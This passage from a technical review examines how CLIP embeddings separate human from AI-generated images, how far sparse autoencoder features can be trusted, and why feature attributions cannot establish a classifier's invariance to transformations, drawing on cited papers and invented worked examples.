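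Asperti (2026), in *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space*, looked for the cause in the images themselves, using paintings instead of photographs. He embedded human and AI-generated paintings together and found the two directions in which the embeddings varied most. The two kinds of painting largely separated along these directions, although the calculation used no labels.

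He then changed the images to see what the separation depended on. The separation remained when he converted the images to greyscale and when he shrank them to 112 by 112 pixels, but it mostly disappeared at 24 by 24. A classifier given random crops was right 94% of the time when the crops were 40% as wide as the image's shorter side, and 52% when they were 10% as wide. This suggests the difference is in medium-sized structure rather than fine texture or overall composition.

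Asperti also concludes that compression artefacts are not responsible, because re-saving the images as PNG files left the embeddings unchanged. But PNG preserves every pixel, including any damage from earlier compression, so the shrinking test is better evidence. Another possible cause is that the images of human paintings are photographs of physical objects. Their darkest red value averaged 20 on a scale of 0 to 255, compared with 6 for the generated images. Normalising the intensities only slightly changed how the embeddings were arranged, but other traces of photographing a canvas could remain.

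To find out which image changes matter to CLIP, Asperti used inversion, which works backwards from the embedding to the pixels. Starting from an image x₀, he searched for a small change δ that moved the embedding f(x) as far as possible along a chosen direction v:

$$x = x_0 + \delta, \qquad \delta = \varepsilon\tanh(u), \qquad p(x) = \langle f(x) - \mu,\, v\rangle$$

Here μ is the average embedding and ε limits how much any pixel can change. The search adjusts u to raise or lower p, with a penalty for noisy changes. In one example, p moved far across the plot, from 0.03 to 0.43. No pixel changed by more than 0.044 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the edited painting looked almost the same to a person.

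This shows that CLIP is sensitive to changes people barely notice, but not that such changes distinguish human from AI paintings. Small, deliberately chosen changes can change the output of most neural networks. Running the same search along random directions would help show whether these two directions are special.

Asperti's comparison with simpler image statistics is more informative. Scattering, which measures the strength of patterns at several scales and how the scales interact, performed best. AI paintings had stronger scattering responses at every scale. A small neural network using these measurements could predict about 60% of the variance along each direction.

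Asperti then edited images to change their *predicted* position and measured how far CLIP's embedding moved. It moved about 0.02 on average, a quarter of what inverting CLIP directly achieved. Better prediction didn't lead to more movement. Edits based on one linear model that explained 32% of the variance along the main direction moved the embedding by 0.018, while edits based on a neural network that explained 60% moved it by 0.015. A statistic can therefore predict an embedding well without being what CLIP responds to. Asperti speculates that the stronger responses occur because training rewards generators for sharp and coherent images, but he can't rule out hidden watermarks.

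### Using the explanations to improve transfer

Gaintseva and colleagues improved transfer between generators by removing numbers from the embedding. They trained a probe on one generator, tested it on another, and repeatedly deleted the number whose removal raised accuracy most. Accuracy kept rising until over 90% of the numbers were gone. In one experiment, average accuracy across generators rose from 78.3% to 80.4%. Excluding the two generators used in the search, it rose from 77.7% to 79.7%, so the gain wasn't limited to them. For transfer between GANs and diffusion models, the best average gain was about 6 points.

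They also tried training probes on only the three attention heads that transferred best between two generators. With the smaller CLIP model, this raised average accuracy from 72.2% to as much as 78.5%. With the larger one, five of the six choices of generators lowered accuracy. In both experiments they chose the heads by accuracy and looked up their meanings afterwards, so the gains don't show that the explanations helped.

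Other methods make more direct use of what researchers know about CLIP, though they select broad kinds of information rather than a named cue such as blur:

- Or and Azencot (2025), in *Unraveling Hidden Representations*, reasoned that the last layers mostly represent an image's meaning, and used the middle layers instead. These separated real and generated images better, and 15 training images were enough for over 90% average accuracy.
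- *NS-Net* (2025) and *When Detectors Forget Forensics* (2026) remove directions that represent what an image is about, so that the detector has to rely on other traces.
- *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) uses the text embeddings of "a real photo" and "AI generated" as the probe's starting weights. The paper's reason is that PE's embeddings separate the classes clearly, but a probe with random starting weights doesn't make good use of this.

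Neither Gaintseva and colleagues nor Willi and colleagues suppressed a cue that their explanation had identified and then measured transfer again. In Willi and colleagues' experiments, more varied training data helped most. Average precision on CF-Eval rose from 0.79 with the best single training dataset to 0.93 with all three. An existing detector trained on images from 4,803 generators reached 0.99 on CF-Eval, but only 0.87 on SynthCLIC.

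## Tests of whether sparse autoencoder features can be trusted

Dreyer and colleagues were able to discover that their melanoma probe relied on red because their SAE had learned a feature for red. Another SAE might not have learned one, and some features that look meaningful may be accidents of training. Researchers have tested SAE features by comparing them with random directions, retraining SAEs to see which features reappear, and checking whether the usual measures of interpretability agree with each other.

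### Random directions can look meaningful

Photos with similar content tend to have similar embeddings, so the photos furthest along even a random direction will often resemble one another, and a person could easily label them. A coherent set of top images for a feature is therefore weak evidence that the SAE learned anything.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how well an SAE performs when part of it stays random. They trained ordinary SAEs on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, along with three restricted versions:

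- With a *frozen decoder*, the feature directions keep their random starting values, and the SAE learns only when to activate them.
- With a *soft-frozen decoder*, each direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.
- With a *frozen encoder*, random weights determine what each feature responds to, and the SAE learns only the activation thresholds and the directions.

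The table shows results for one type of SAE on a middle layer of Gemma. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the SAE reconstructs. Probing accuracy measures how well the best single feature predicts a concept such as sentiment, where guessing would score 0.5. The editing score measures whether swapping features can make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language is spoken in Paris.

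| Version | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In another test, a language model described each feature in words and then used the description to predict which texts would activate the feature. Its predictions were correct 90% of the time for the trained SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen one.

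The results of Korznikov and colleagues support a weaker claim than their conclusion that the baselines match trained SAEs. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that start, so the soft-frozen SAE has room to learn. The fully frozen decoder is a stricter baseline, and it did much worse at editing. Across all layers and models, trained SAEs did significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 comparisons of probing and 20 of 30 comparisons of editing. On the other layer and on Llama, nearly all the editing scores were close to 0.5, which is about what an edit that changed nothing would score, so we can learn little from those comparisons.

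The small gap in probing is still a reason for caution, because almost any concept will match some of this dictionary's 73,728 features by chance.

The researchers also ran a small check on CLIP, comparing published SAEs for layers 3, 5, 7 and 9 of ViT-B/32 with completely random SAEs. They looked at ImageNet photos that activated rarely active features to different degrees. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 showed clearer concepts than the random ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous, with no sharp difference. The researchers judged the images by eye and gave no scores. They also tested only earlier layers of the 12-layer encoder, while Dreyer and colleagues trained their SAEs on the output of the last layer, so the check does not show whether the features Dreyer and colleagues found are better than random ones.

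The deletion tests also don't show that the learned features are better than random directions. The attribution formula works for any set of directions, so deleting the random directions that contribute most to a score would lower the score too. Dreyer and colleagues compared their rankings with a random order of the learned features, which tests the ranking but not the dictionary. A developer could add the missing baseline by training an SAE on the same embeddings with its decoder fixed at random directions, then checking how many plausible labels and alarms it produces.

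Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial vectors of 100 numbers, built from 3,200 known directions with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. The top-k type, which Dreyer and colleagues use, recovered 43% of the true directions, and the other three recovered 7 to 9%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common. If SAEs for CLIP behave similarly, a cue that appears in few training photos may never get its own feature, even if the reconstruction looks good.

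*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes how SAEs and other methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks that have random weights and so have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to social emotions in a dead salmon. The paper recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternatives.

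### Training the SAE again

SAE training starts from random numbers determined by a *seed*, and SAEs trained on the same data from different seeds learn different sets of features. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that two SAEs for Llama 3 8B shared only about 30% of their features.

Such counts usually compare directions, but two features can point the same way and still be active on different images. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore compared what happens when each feature is removed:

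1. Train five SAEs from different seeds on the same layer of an image encoder.
2. Pair each feature in one SAE with one in another, so that the paired directions agree as closely as possible overall.
3. Subtract a feature's contribution from the layer, run the remaining layers, and record the change δ in the encoder's output.
4. Do the same with the matching feature, and call the change δ′.

The error, summed over 500 test images, is

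$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta\rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta\rVert^2}$$

Li counts an ablation as carrying over if ε is at most 0.25. A change in the same direction but half as large would barely pass.

The experiment used SigLIP, the close relative of CLIP, and DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions. It did not test CLIP.

| Encoder and layer | Features in the SAE | Active at each position | Pairs that carry over | Features that carry over to all four other SAEs |
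|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 70% | 58% |

Each row covers 2,560 pairs. No ablation carried over to an SAE whose directions were left random, and none did when Li shuffled the pairs. This supports the claim that training finds structure a random dictionary lacks, and it is better evidence than the language-model scores. When Li measured only the one vector per image that a classifier would use, the share of pairs in which the ablation carried over was similar, from 13% to 69%.

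The three settings differ in several ways, so it's unclear what causes the large spread. The rates could be quite different for Dreyer and colleagues' SAEs, because Li trained the SAEs on only 4,000 photos and with more active features than their 64.

The last column shows that some SigLIP features carry over to nearly every new SAE, while others rarely carry over. If every feature had the same independent 41% chance of carrying over to each new SAE, only about 3% would carry over to all four, but 33% did.

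A feature could also fail the test because the second SAE splits it into several. To check this, Li fitted a weighted sum of all the second SAE's features to each original feature. The number of features that passed rose only from 304 to 345 in the worst setting and from 1,790 to 1,852 in the best. Li also cites Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the subspaces that groups of features span reappear more reliably than single features. Both findings can be true, because two groups of features can span the same subspace but be active on different images.

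### Predicting which features will return

With two SAEs, a developer can predict the result of Li's test without running the later layers. The prediction uses the same error, calculated from what the two features add at the layer itself:

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Here c is the cosine similarity of the two directions, ρ measures how similar their patterns of activation are, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. When the directions are nearly identical (c = 0.98) and the strengths are equal (r = 1), a pair with ρ = 0.95 has an error of 0.14 and would pass, but a pair with ρ = 0.6 has an error of 0.82 and would fail.

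This rule was wrong for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, compared with 57 to 86 for a rule that used only the features' directions. For an SAE on CLIP's last layer, only a LayerNorm and a projection remain, so agreement at the layer should be almost sufficient.

Lim and colleagues tried to predict feature stability from a single SAE. They trained top-k SAEs on Pythia-70m, a small language model, and called a feature stable if the SAEs trained with the other two seeds each had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. The share of stable features was 64% with 64 active features, 56% with 128, and 3% with 256.

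The best single predictor of a feature's stability was how close it lies to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary, with an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.61 for how often the feature is active. Combining six such statistics gave 0.87. Crowded features were more stable than isolated ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The matched features were mostly active on the same text, with a median correlation of 0.90, which suggests that crowded features were not just being matched to neighbours of their true counterparts in the other SAE.

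Lim and colleagues did not test the predictor on CLIP, and it may not transfer directly. On GPT-2, another language model, its AUROC was 0.77 after they rescaled the statistics for that model and 0.41, worse than guessing, without rescaling. Someone using the predictor on CLIP would first have to retrain a few SAEs to check that it works there.

### Measures of meaning that disagree

A feature can reappear consistently without meaning anything to people. Li wanted to check whether matched features kept the same name, but could reliably name fewer than one feature in ten using annotations of everyday objects.

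*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) compares several automatic measures of interpretability. It uses SAEs of three types, trained on three encoders (DINOv2, an ordinary vision transformer and SigLIP) with three image datasets, for 27 combinations in all. None of the encoders was CLIP, and the SAEs worked on vectors for individual patches, not on whole-image embeddings.

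One measure was new to vision SAEs, an *autointerpretability score* adapted from research on language models:

1. A model that describes images captions each of 16 squares in a photo.
2. A language model reads the captions for five photos that strongly activate a feature, together with the activations, and guesses the concept.
3. It uses the guess to predict the activations on ten other photos, five of which activate the feature strongly and five of which are random.
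4. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

The *monosemanticity score* instead measures how similar the images that activate a feature are. Here are the two scores for three of the combinations:

| SAE type, encoder and dataset | Variance explained | Monosemanticity | Autointerpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, vision transformer, birds | 96% | 0.106 | 0.16 |
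| Top-k, vision transformer, birds | 95% | 0.058 | 0.02 |
| Matching pursuit, DINOv2, ImageNet | 98% | 0.001 | 0.43 |

Across all 27 combinations, monosemanticity and autointerpretability scores did not correlate strongly with each other or with any other measure. The combination with the highest monosemanticity had a modest autointerpretability score, and monosemanticity was almost zero in the combination with the highest autointerpretability. Only three pairs of measures had a correlation stronger than 0.6, and two of those were the opposite of what theory predicts. For example, SAEs with fewer active features should have nearly perpendicular feature directions, but their directions were more alike.

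However, these SAEs are not typical. The standard type had half of its features active at once and the top-k type had a fifth, compared with 0.2% for the SAEs of Dreyer and colleagues. The correlations may also mostly reflect differences between the types of SAE, since there were only three.

The human check on the autointerpretability score was small, with sixteen people predicting the activations of two features, for branches and for water. Over 14 images, the score based on the language model's predictions correlated at 0.62 with the score based on the people's predictions (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). Shuffling the captions lowered the score from 0.35 to about zero in one test, so the score does depend on the captions. But a feature for something that captions leave out, such as file compression, could get a low score.

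So a high value on one of these measures isn't enough to trust a label. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) takes a more direct approach by comparing features with known answers. According to Chiaburu and colleagues, it uses annotated photos of birds and everyday scenes. Li says it also makes controlled changes to images, much as Dreyer and colleagues did when they doubled the red in photos of skin lesions.

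### Making the dictionary reproducible

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) tries to fix the instability of sparse autoencoder features. It proves that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct every vector equally well while activating different features.

An invented example shows why this matters for debugging. A photo's embedding contains 4 units of grass and 5 units of sheep, and a linear probe adds one point to the "sheep" score for each unit of either. Two SAEs describe the embedding differently:

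| SAE | Feature | Grass and sheep per unit | Activation | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | grass | 1 and 0 | 4 | 4 |
| A | sheep | 0 and 1 | 5 | 5 |
| B | field with a few sheep | 1 and 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| B | flock on grass | 0.5 and 1 | 4 | 6 |

Both SAEs rebuild the embedding perfectly with two active features, and both explain the full score of 9. SAE A shows that grass adds 4 points. With SAE B, the developer sees only features that include sheep, and so may never suspect that grass raises the score, even though the probe is the same.

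Nelson and colleagues make three changes to the top-k SAE. They allow negative activations, so that one direction can represent two opposites. They penalise pairs of directions that are likely to be active together and are far from perpendicular, which would discourage SAE B because its two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Finally, they let the encoder update its selection of features over five steps.

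They also prove that two training runs will give nearly the same features, apart from order and sign, if the reconstruction error is low enough, the right-angle condition roughly holds, and the data are varied enough. After the paper was accepted, they checked the proof by computer, found that one assumption was too weak, and replaced it.

On artificial data, the full method was almost perfectly reproducible. The results on real DINOv2 activations were mixed. In this table each row adds one change, and overlap is the number of features active in both SAEs divided by the number active in either:

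| Version | Reconstruction error | Overlap between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k SAE | 0.217 | 0.519 |
| Negative activations | 0.235 | 0.524 |
| Right-angle penalty | 0.237 | 0.585 |
| Five-step encoder | 0.191 | 0.356 |

With 40 active features per SAE, an overlap of 0.519 means about 27 are shared, and 0.585 means about 30. The penalty thus makes the features somewhat more stable but the reconstruction worse. The five-step encoder gives the best reconstruction and the least stable features. No version achieved both lower error and better stability on DINOv2, although Nelson and colleagues promise both in the abstract. They acknowledge that stability on real activations is far from perfect, and they did not test CLIP.

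### Useful without being unique

A developer may not need a reproducible dictionary. If removing a feature changes predictions as its label suggests, the feature is useful even if no other SAE contains it. Results from Nelson and colleagues on the language model Pythia-160M give this argument some support. They measured how well each SAE could remove a spurious correlation from a probe by setting features to zero. The ordinary top-k SAE did best, scoring 0.381 compared with 0.348 for the version with the right-angle penalty, although its active features overlapped less between seeds (0.398 compared with 0.526). Nelson and colleagues suggest that the task may favour the top-k SAE, because zero clearly means "absent" when activations can't be negative.

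The editing scores of Korznikov and colleagues also support the argument, but they show its limits. An SAE whose directions had stayed near their random starting values edited facts as well as a trained one. Edits can therefore be useful even when the SAE hasn't found the model's own concepts, so a successful edit doesn't show that it has.

Nelson and colleagues object that if two SAEs find different mechanisms in a model, they can't both be right. This is a serious problem for claims about CLIP, such as "CLIP represents redness with this feature", but it matters less for claims about a classifier, such as "this probe misses more melanomas when the photo is redder", because a developer can check those without an SAE.

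A feature has to be tested on predictions about something new, because deleting it from the last layer largely repeats the attribution calculation. Its usefulness is much stronger evidence for trusting it when it predicts what happens on edited photos or on photos that nobody used to find it.

### When a shortcut appears in only one dictionary

A real shortcut may not appear as a feature in another SAE. In the invented example, the probe relies on grass whichever SAE the developer trains, but only SAE A has a feature for it. In Li's experiments, 30% to 88% of matched ablations failed to carry over, so a missing match is weak evidence against a shortcut. A developer who finds no match should look at the photos that activated the original feature and check which of the new SAE's features are active on them.

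A match is more informative, because matches almost never passed Li's test in the controls. It suggests that the feature is not an accident of one training run. Its label could still be wrong, because two SAEs trained on the same photos can learn the same feature and both copies can get the same wrong label.

The classifier's behaviour must reappear in tests that don't depend on the SAE, such as replacing the grass in photos of sheep or comparing accuracy on photos with and without grass.

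For the same reason, a search with one SAE can't show that a classifier has no shortcuts. Training several SAEs and collecting the suspicious features from all of them makes a cue more likely to appear in a recognisable form. The extra SAEs will also produce more false alarms, and a random baseline helps to estimate how many.

Instability also affects repairs. The melanoma repair used the red feature only to select photos, and a red feature from another SAE would probably select many of the same ones. A repair that deletes the feature depends more on the particular SAE. A developer comparing a classifier's attributions before and after a repair should use the same SAE both times. Otherwise, a cue could seem to disappear only because the second SAE has no feature for it.

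## Why a feature explanation does not establish invariance

Even with a reproducible dictionary and correct labels, an explanation describes only the image that the encoder processed. Suppose a classifier labels a photo "zebra", and the explanation lists stripes and grass but not the photo's orientation. A developer can't conclude from this that the classifier would still label the photo "zebra" if someone turned it on its side.

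### Embedding, score and label

A function f is *invariant* to a transformation T if f(Tx) = f(x) for every image x. For a classifier built on CLIP, f could be the embedding, a class score or the predicted label, and invariance is a stronger claim for some of these than for others:

| What stays the same | What must then stay the same | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| The embedding | Every score and label of every classifier built on it | Nothing computed from the embedding |
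| All of one classifier's scores | That classifier's label | The embedding, and other classifiers' scores |
| The score of one class | Nothing else | The other scores, and so the label |
| The label | Nothing else | The scores and the embedding |

A linear probe with a single output computes its score as a weighted sum of the embedding's 768 numbers. The embedding can move in 767 independent directions at right angles to the probe's weights without changing that score. Scores can also change without changing the label. If "zebra" falls from 0.30 to 0.27 and "horse" stays at 0.22, the label is still "zebra".

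Accuracy on transformed images is therefore weak evidence that the encoder is invariant. *Is Robustness To Transformations Driven by Invariant Neural Representations?* (Zaidi, Boix and colleagues, 2020) points out that a network trained on blurred images might recognise them because some of its parts specialise in blurred images and others in sharp ones. To separate this from invariance, the paper tests the network on transformed images from categories it saw only untransformed during training, where an invariant representation should still help. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) also measures invariance separately from accuracy. A classifier can be perfectly invariant but inaccurate, for example if it labels every image "dog".

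An embedding that changes may still change in a predictable way, a property called *equivariance*. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, treat invariance as the special case in which the transformation has no effect. For a transformation g, equivariance means

$$f(\rho_1(g)\,x) = \rho_2(g)\,f(x)$$

where ρ₁(g) transforms the image and ρ₂(g) is a linear map that transforms the output in the same way for every image. If ρ₂(g) leaves the output alone, f is invariant. A program that outlines cats should be equivariant to shifts, because the outline should move with the cat. A program that only names the animal should be invariant to them.

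Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, measured both properties on pictures of simple shapes. They turned the pictures by multiples of 90 degrees and tried to predict the new activations, first by assuming that nothing had changed and then with a learned linear map. The table shows the R² of each prediction, which is 1 if the prediction is perfect:

| Network | Assuming no change | Learned linear map |
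|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.176 | 0.993 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.668 | 0.998 |
| Vision transformer | 0.950 | 0.981 |

The convolutional network is far from invariant, but its activations change in an almost entirely predictable way. The vision transformer, which was trained on ImageNet and is not CLIP, is much closer to invariant.

### What an attribution leaves out

Let θ be the strength of a transformation, such as the angle of a turn or the amount of blur, with θ = 0 for the original image. As θ grows, the feature activations a_j and the SAE's reconstruction error ε may change, and the score y may change with them. By the chain rule,

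$$\frac{dy}{d\theta} = \sum_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}\,\frac{da_j}{d\theta} \;+\; \frac{\partial y}{\partial \varepsilon}\cdot\frac{d\varepsilon}{d\theta}$$

The first factor in each product measures how strongly the score responds to a feature, and the second measures how strongly that feature responds to the transformation. The last term does the same for the reconstruction error.

An attribution supplies the first factor. With activation times gradient, dividing a feature's attribution by its activation gives exactly ∂y/∂a_j. But the method uses only one image, so it can't determine da_j/dθ. Measuring that requires transforming the image and running the encoder again. A large attribution for "stripes" means that the score would change if the activation changed, but the activation might stay the same when the photo is rotated.

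The explanation also omits inactive features, because their attributions are zero. At most 64 of the thousands of features in Dreyer and colleagues' SAE are active on any one photo, and turning the photo could activate some of the others. When one feature enters the top 64, another drops out, and the reconstruction jumps. The encoder's vector doesn't jump, so the error jumps by the same amount in the opposite direction. The formula therefore applies only between switches. Across a switch, the developer has to compare the activations and errors directly.

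Knowing both factors for the original image wouldn't establish invariance, because they can change as θ grows. Suppose the score at rotation angle θ is 0.3 + 0.3 cos θ. It is 0.6 for the upright photo, 0.3 after a quarter turn and 0 after a half turn, but its slope at θ = 0 is zero because the score is highest there. A classifier trained on upright photos could easily behave this way.

The closest published relative of this argument is Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*. A Lie derivative measures how a function starts to depart from equivariance under a very small transformation. Gruver and colleagues split it over a network's N layers:

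$$\mathcal{L}(f_N\circ\dots\circ f_1) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} df_{N:i+1}\;\mathcal{L}f_i$$

Each term multiplies the error that layer i introduces by how much the later layers magnify or shrink it. For small shifts in vision transformers, cutting the image into patches caused a large share of the error, and the other nonlinear layers contributed about equally to the rest. Gruver and colleagues also prove that if the derivative is zero for every image, the function is equivariant to every transformation that small steps can reach.

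Gruver and colleagues split the change by layer, not by feature, and do not discuss attributions. The conclusion that a feature explanation can't establish invariance is an inference from the chain rule, and neither they nor Dreyer and colleagues report it.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a related theorem about attributions to inputs, such as pixels. An input can have the same attribution in two models even though increasing it raises one model's output and lowers the other's. The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over some reference inputs. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions that each take one input, each input's attribution depends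 only on its own function.

Activation times gradient falls outside the theorem because its attributions for a cosine similarity add up to about zero. Bilodeau and colleagues also show that a plain gradient correctly describes the effect of a small enough change. But this helps only if the gradient is taken with respect to what changes. When a photo is rotated, the angle changes, but the attribution uses the gradient with respect to an activation.

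### Stripes and grass

An example with invented numbers shows how much one explanation can leave open. A linear probe scores photos for "zebra" by adding 0.4 times the activation of "stripes" to 0.2 times the activation of "grass". It answers "zebra" if the total is above 0.5. Three encoders give both features an activation of 1 on the upright photo, but respond differently to a quarter turn:

| Photo and encoder | Stripes | Grass | Score | Share from stripes |
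|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright, all three encoders | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 67% |
| Turned, encoder A | 0.5 | 2 | 0.6 | 33% |
| Turned, encoder B | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 67% |
| Turned, encoder C | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 50% |

The explanation of the upright photo is the same for all three encoders, with 0.4 from stripes and 0.2 from grass. With encoder B, nothing changes. With encoder C, the stripes weaken and the probe no longer answers "zebra". With encoder A, the stripes weaken by the same amount, but the extra grass makes up for it:

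$$0.4\times(-0.5) + 0.2\times(+1) = 0$$

The score is invariant to this turn, although the embedding isn't. That invariance depends on the probe's weights as well as on the encoder. If a second developer trains a probe on encoder A and gets weights of 0.4 and 0.1, turning the photo lowers that probe's score from 0.5 to 0.4, a drop that the first developer's test would not have revealed.

It may seem that comparing the explanations of the two photos would settle the matter. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, provide a way to do this. If e(x) is the explanation of image x and G is a set of transformations, they define

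$$\mathrm{Inv}_G(e,x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G} s\big[e(\rho(g)\,x),\,e(x)\big]$$

where s measures how similar two explanations are, for instance by cosine similarity. But they use it to evaluate explanation methods on models already known to be invariant. If turning a photo doesn't affect the model, a list of concepts shouldn't change either, and a heatmap should turn with the photo.

The measure can mislead when it is used to test the model instead. For encoder A, the attributions change from (0.4, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.4), which gives a cosine similarity of 0.80. For encoder C, they change from (0.4, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.2), which gives 0.95. Encoder C's explanation looks more stable, even though encoder C's score falls by a third and encoder A's doesn't change.

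Crabbé and van der Schaar found a similar mismatch in real networks that were nearly invariant to rotations and reflections. During training, the predictions remained almost invariant while the gradients stopped turning with the image. They warn against assuming that an explanation method that is reliable on an exactly invariant model is also reliable on a nearly invariant one.

An explanation can also be invariant by construction. Crabbé and van der Schaar show that averaging an explanation over all transformed copies of an image makes it invariant, but add that this makes sense only if the model is invariant too. Erdogan and Lucic train their SAE to give an image and its rotated copies the same feature activations, and use a separate matrix to describe how the network's activations change. This helped them detect shapes regardless of orientation. But a developer who looked only at the features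 could wrongly think that the encoder was invariant, because only the matrix describes the change.

### Refuting invariance is easier than establishing it

A feature explanation can provide evidence against invariance. The descriptions that Gandelsman and colleagues found for head 11 in layer 22 of ViT-L include "Sepia-toned photograph" and "High-contrast black and white", which suggests that the head's output would change if someone converted a colour photo to sepia.

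The labels alone don't prove what a direction responds to, because a "sepia" direction might respond to the old-fashioned subjects of sepia photos and not to the photos' colour. Converting a modern photo to sepia would test this. If the head's output changes, the embedding has almost certainly changed too, although changes in other heads could in principle cancel out the effect.

An SAE computes its feature activations from the encoder's vector, so identical vectors must give identical activations. If the "sepia" activation differs between the two versions of the image, their vectors differ too. But the classifier may give that difference no weight, in which case the score stays the same.

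Finding no feature that responds to a transformation does not prove that the embedding is invariant to it. The vocabulary or dictionary may not cover the transformation, as with file compression. The change may also be in the reconstruction error or spread thinly over many features.

Even a complete dictionary with perfect labels wouldn't establish invariance. In encoder C, rotating the photo weakens the "stripes" feature and the classifier fails, even though no feature for "turned photo" activates.

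### Labels from upright photos

An SAE feature's label comes from the images that activate it most, which are mostly upright in an ordinary photo collection. Suppose one feature responds to stripes at any angle and another only to vertical stripes. If upright zebras activate both most strongly, both will be labelled "zebra", and only rotated photos would show the difference.

In *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (2018), Cadena, Weis and colleagues note that researchers have mostly visualised what a unit responds to, and have paid much less attention to which changes it ignores. The images that activate a unit most show what it responds to, but they show little about what it ignores unless they happen to include the relevant changes.

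According to *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023), a network can learn equivariance through features that are themselves invariant, or through groups of features that change together. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) describes an example of the second kind in InceptionV1, where several neurons detect curves at different angles. As the image rotates, one detector becomes less active and another becomes more active. A person would reasonably label all of them "curve", so the word could appear in the explanations of both the upright and the rotated image even though it refers to a different feature in each.

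Erdogan and Lucic point out that an ordinary SAE may need a separate direction for the same object in each orientation. A classifier can weight these directions differently, and the explanation of an upright photo would give only the weight of the upright one.

Gorton's method makes these relationships visible. It resembles an SAE, but learns from matched images:

1. Make 32 versions of each image, using 16 rotations with and without a flip.
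2. Record the network's activations at the corresponding point in every version.
3. Train a dictionary that uses only the activations from the original to rebuild those from all 32 versions.
4. For each feature, compare the parts of its direction that belong to different versions.

If the parts for two rotations are nearly identical, the feature has the same effect on the activations in both. Gorton found that, in an early layer of InceptionV1, a line feature matched itself after a half turn, whereas curve features matched themselves only after a full turn. Because the test was on InceptionV1, it doesn't show which of CLIP's features are invariant.

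### What would show invariance

The most direct test of invariance is to transform copies of many photos and compare their embeddings, scores and labels with those of the originals. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the same general approach of querying the model repeatedly on the changes that matter. In their experiments on image classifiers, every attribution method they tried was about as accurate as guessing when used to predict whether changing a pixel would affect the output.

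Explanations are useful once the comparison has shown a difference. If the "zebra" score falls, the attributions and activations for both photos can show whether the stripe feature weakened, a new feature counted against "zebra", or the reconstruction error changed. If the score stays the same, they can show changes that cancel out, as in encoder A.

The copies should differ from the originals only in the intended way. Turning a photo by 30 degrees leaves empty corners and requires interpolating between pixels, and the encoder may respond to either. Gorton used only points within a circular area to avoid edge effects, and Gruver and colleagues filled empty regions with reflected parts of the image. A quarter turn of a square photo avoids both problems.

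A test at one strength isn't enough to establish invariance. In encoder A, the two changes cancel after a quarter turn, but they might not after an eighth of a turn if the stripes feature weakens before the grass feature strengthens. The developer should therefore record each activation over a range of angles or blur levels.

Judging these measurements is less straightforward. *Studying Invariances of Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) describes an early test in which a neuron counted as invariant if its activity stayed above a threshold when the input was transformed. With a threshold of 0.4, the "stripes" feature in encoder C would count as invariant, even though its activation halves and the classifier fails.

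*Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) instead uses a relative measure of how sensitive the activations are to a transformation. For CLIP, it would make sense to compare how far the transformation moves a photo's embedding with the distance between the embeddings of different photos. If rotating a photo moves its embedding a tenth as far as replacing it with a random photo would, the change may not matter for telling zebras from cars, but it could still matter for telling two species of zebra apart.

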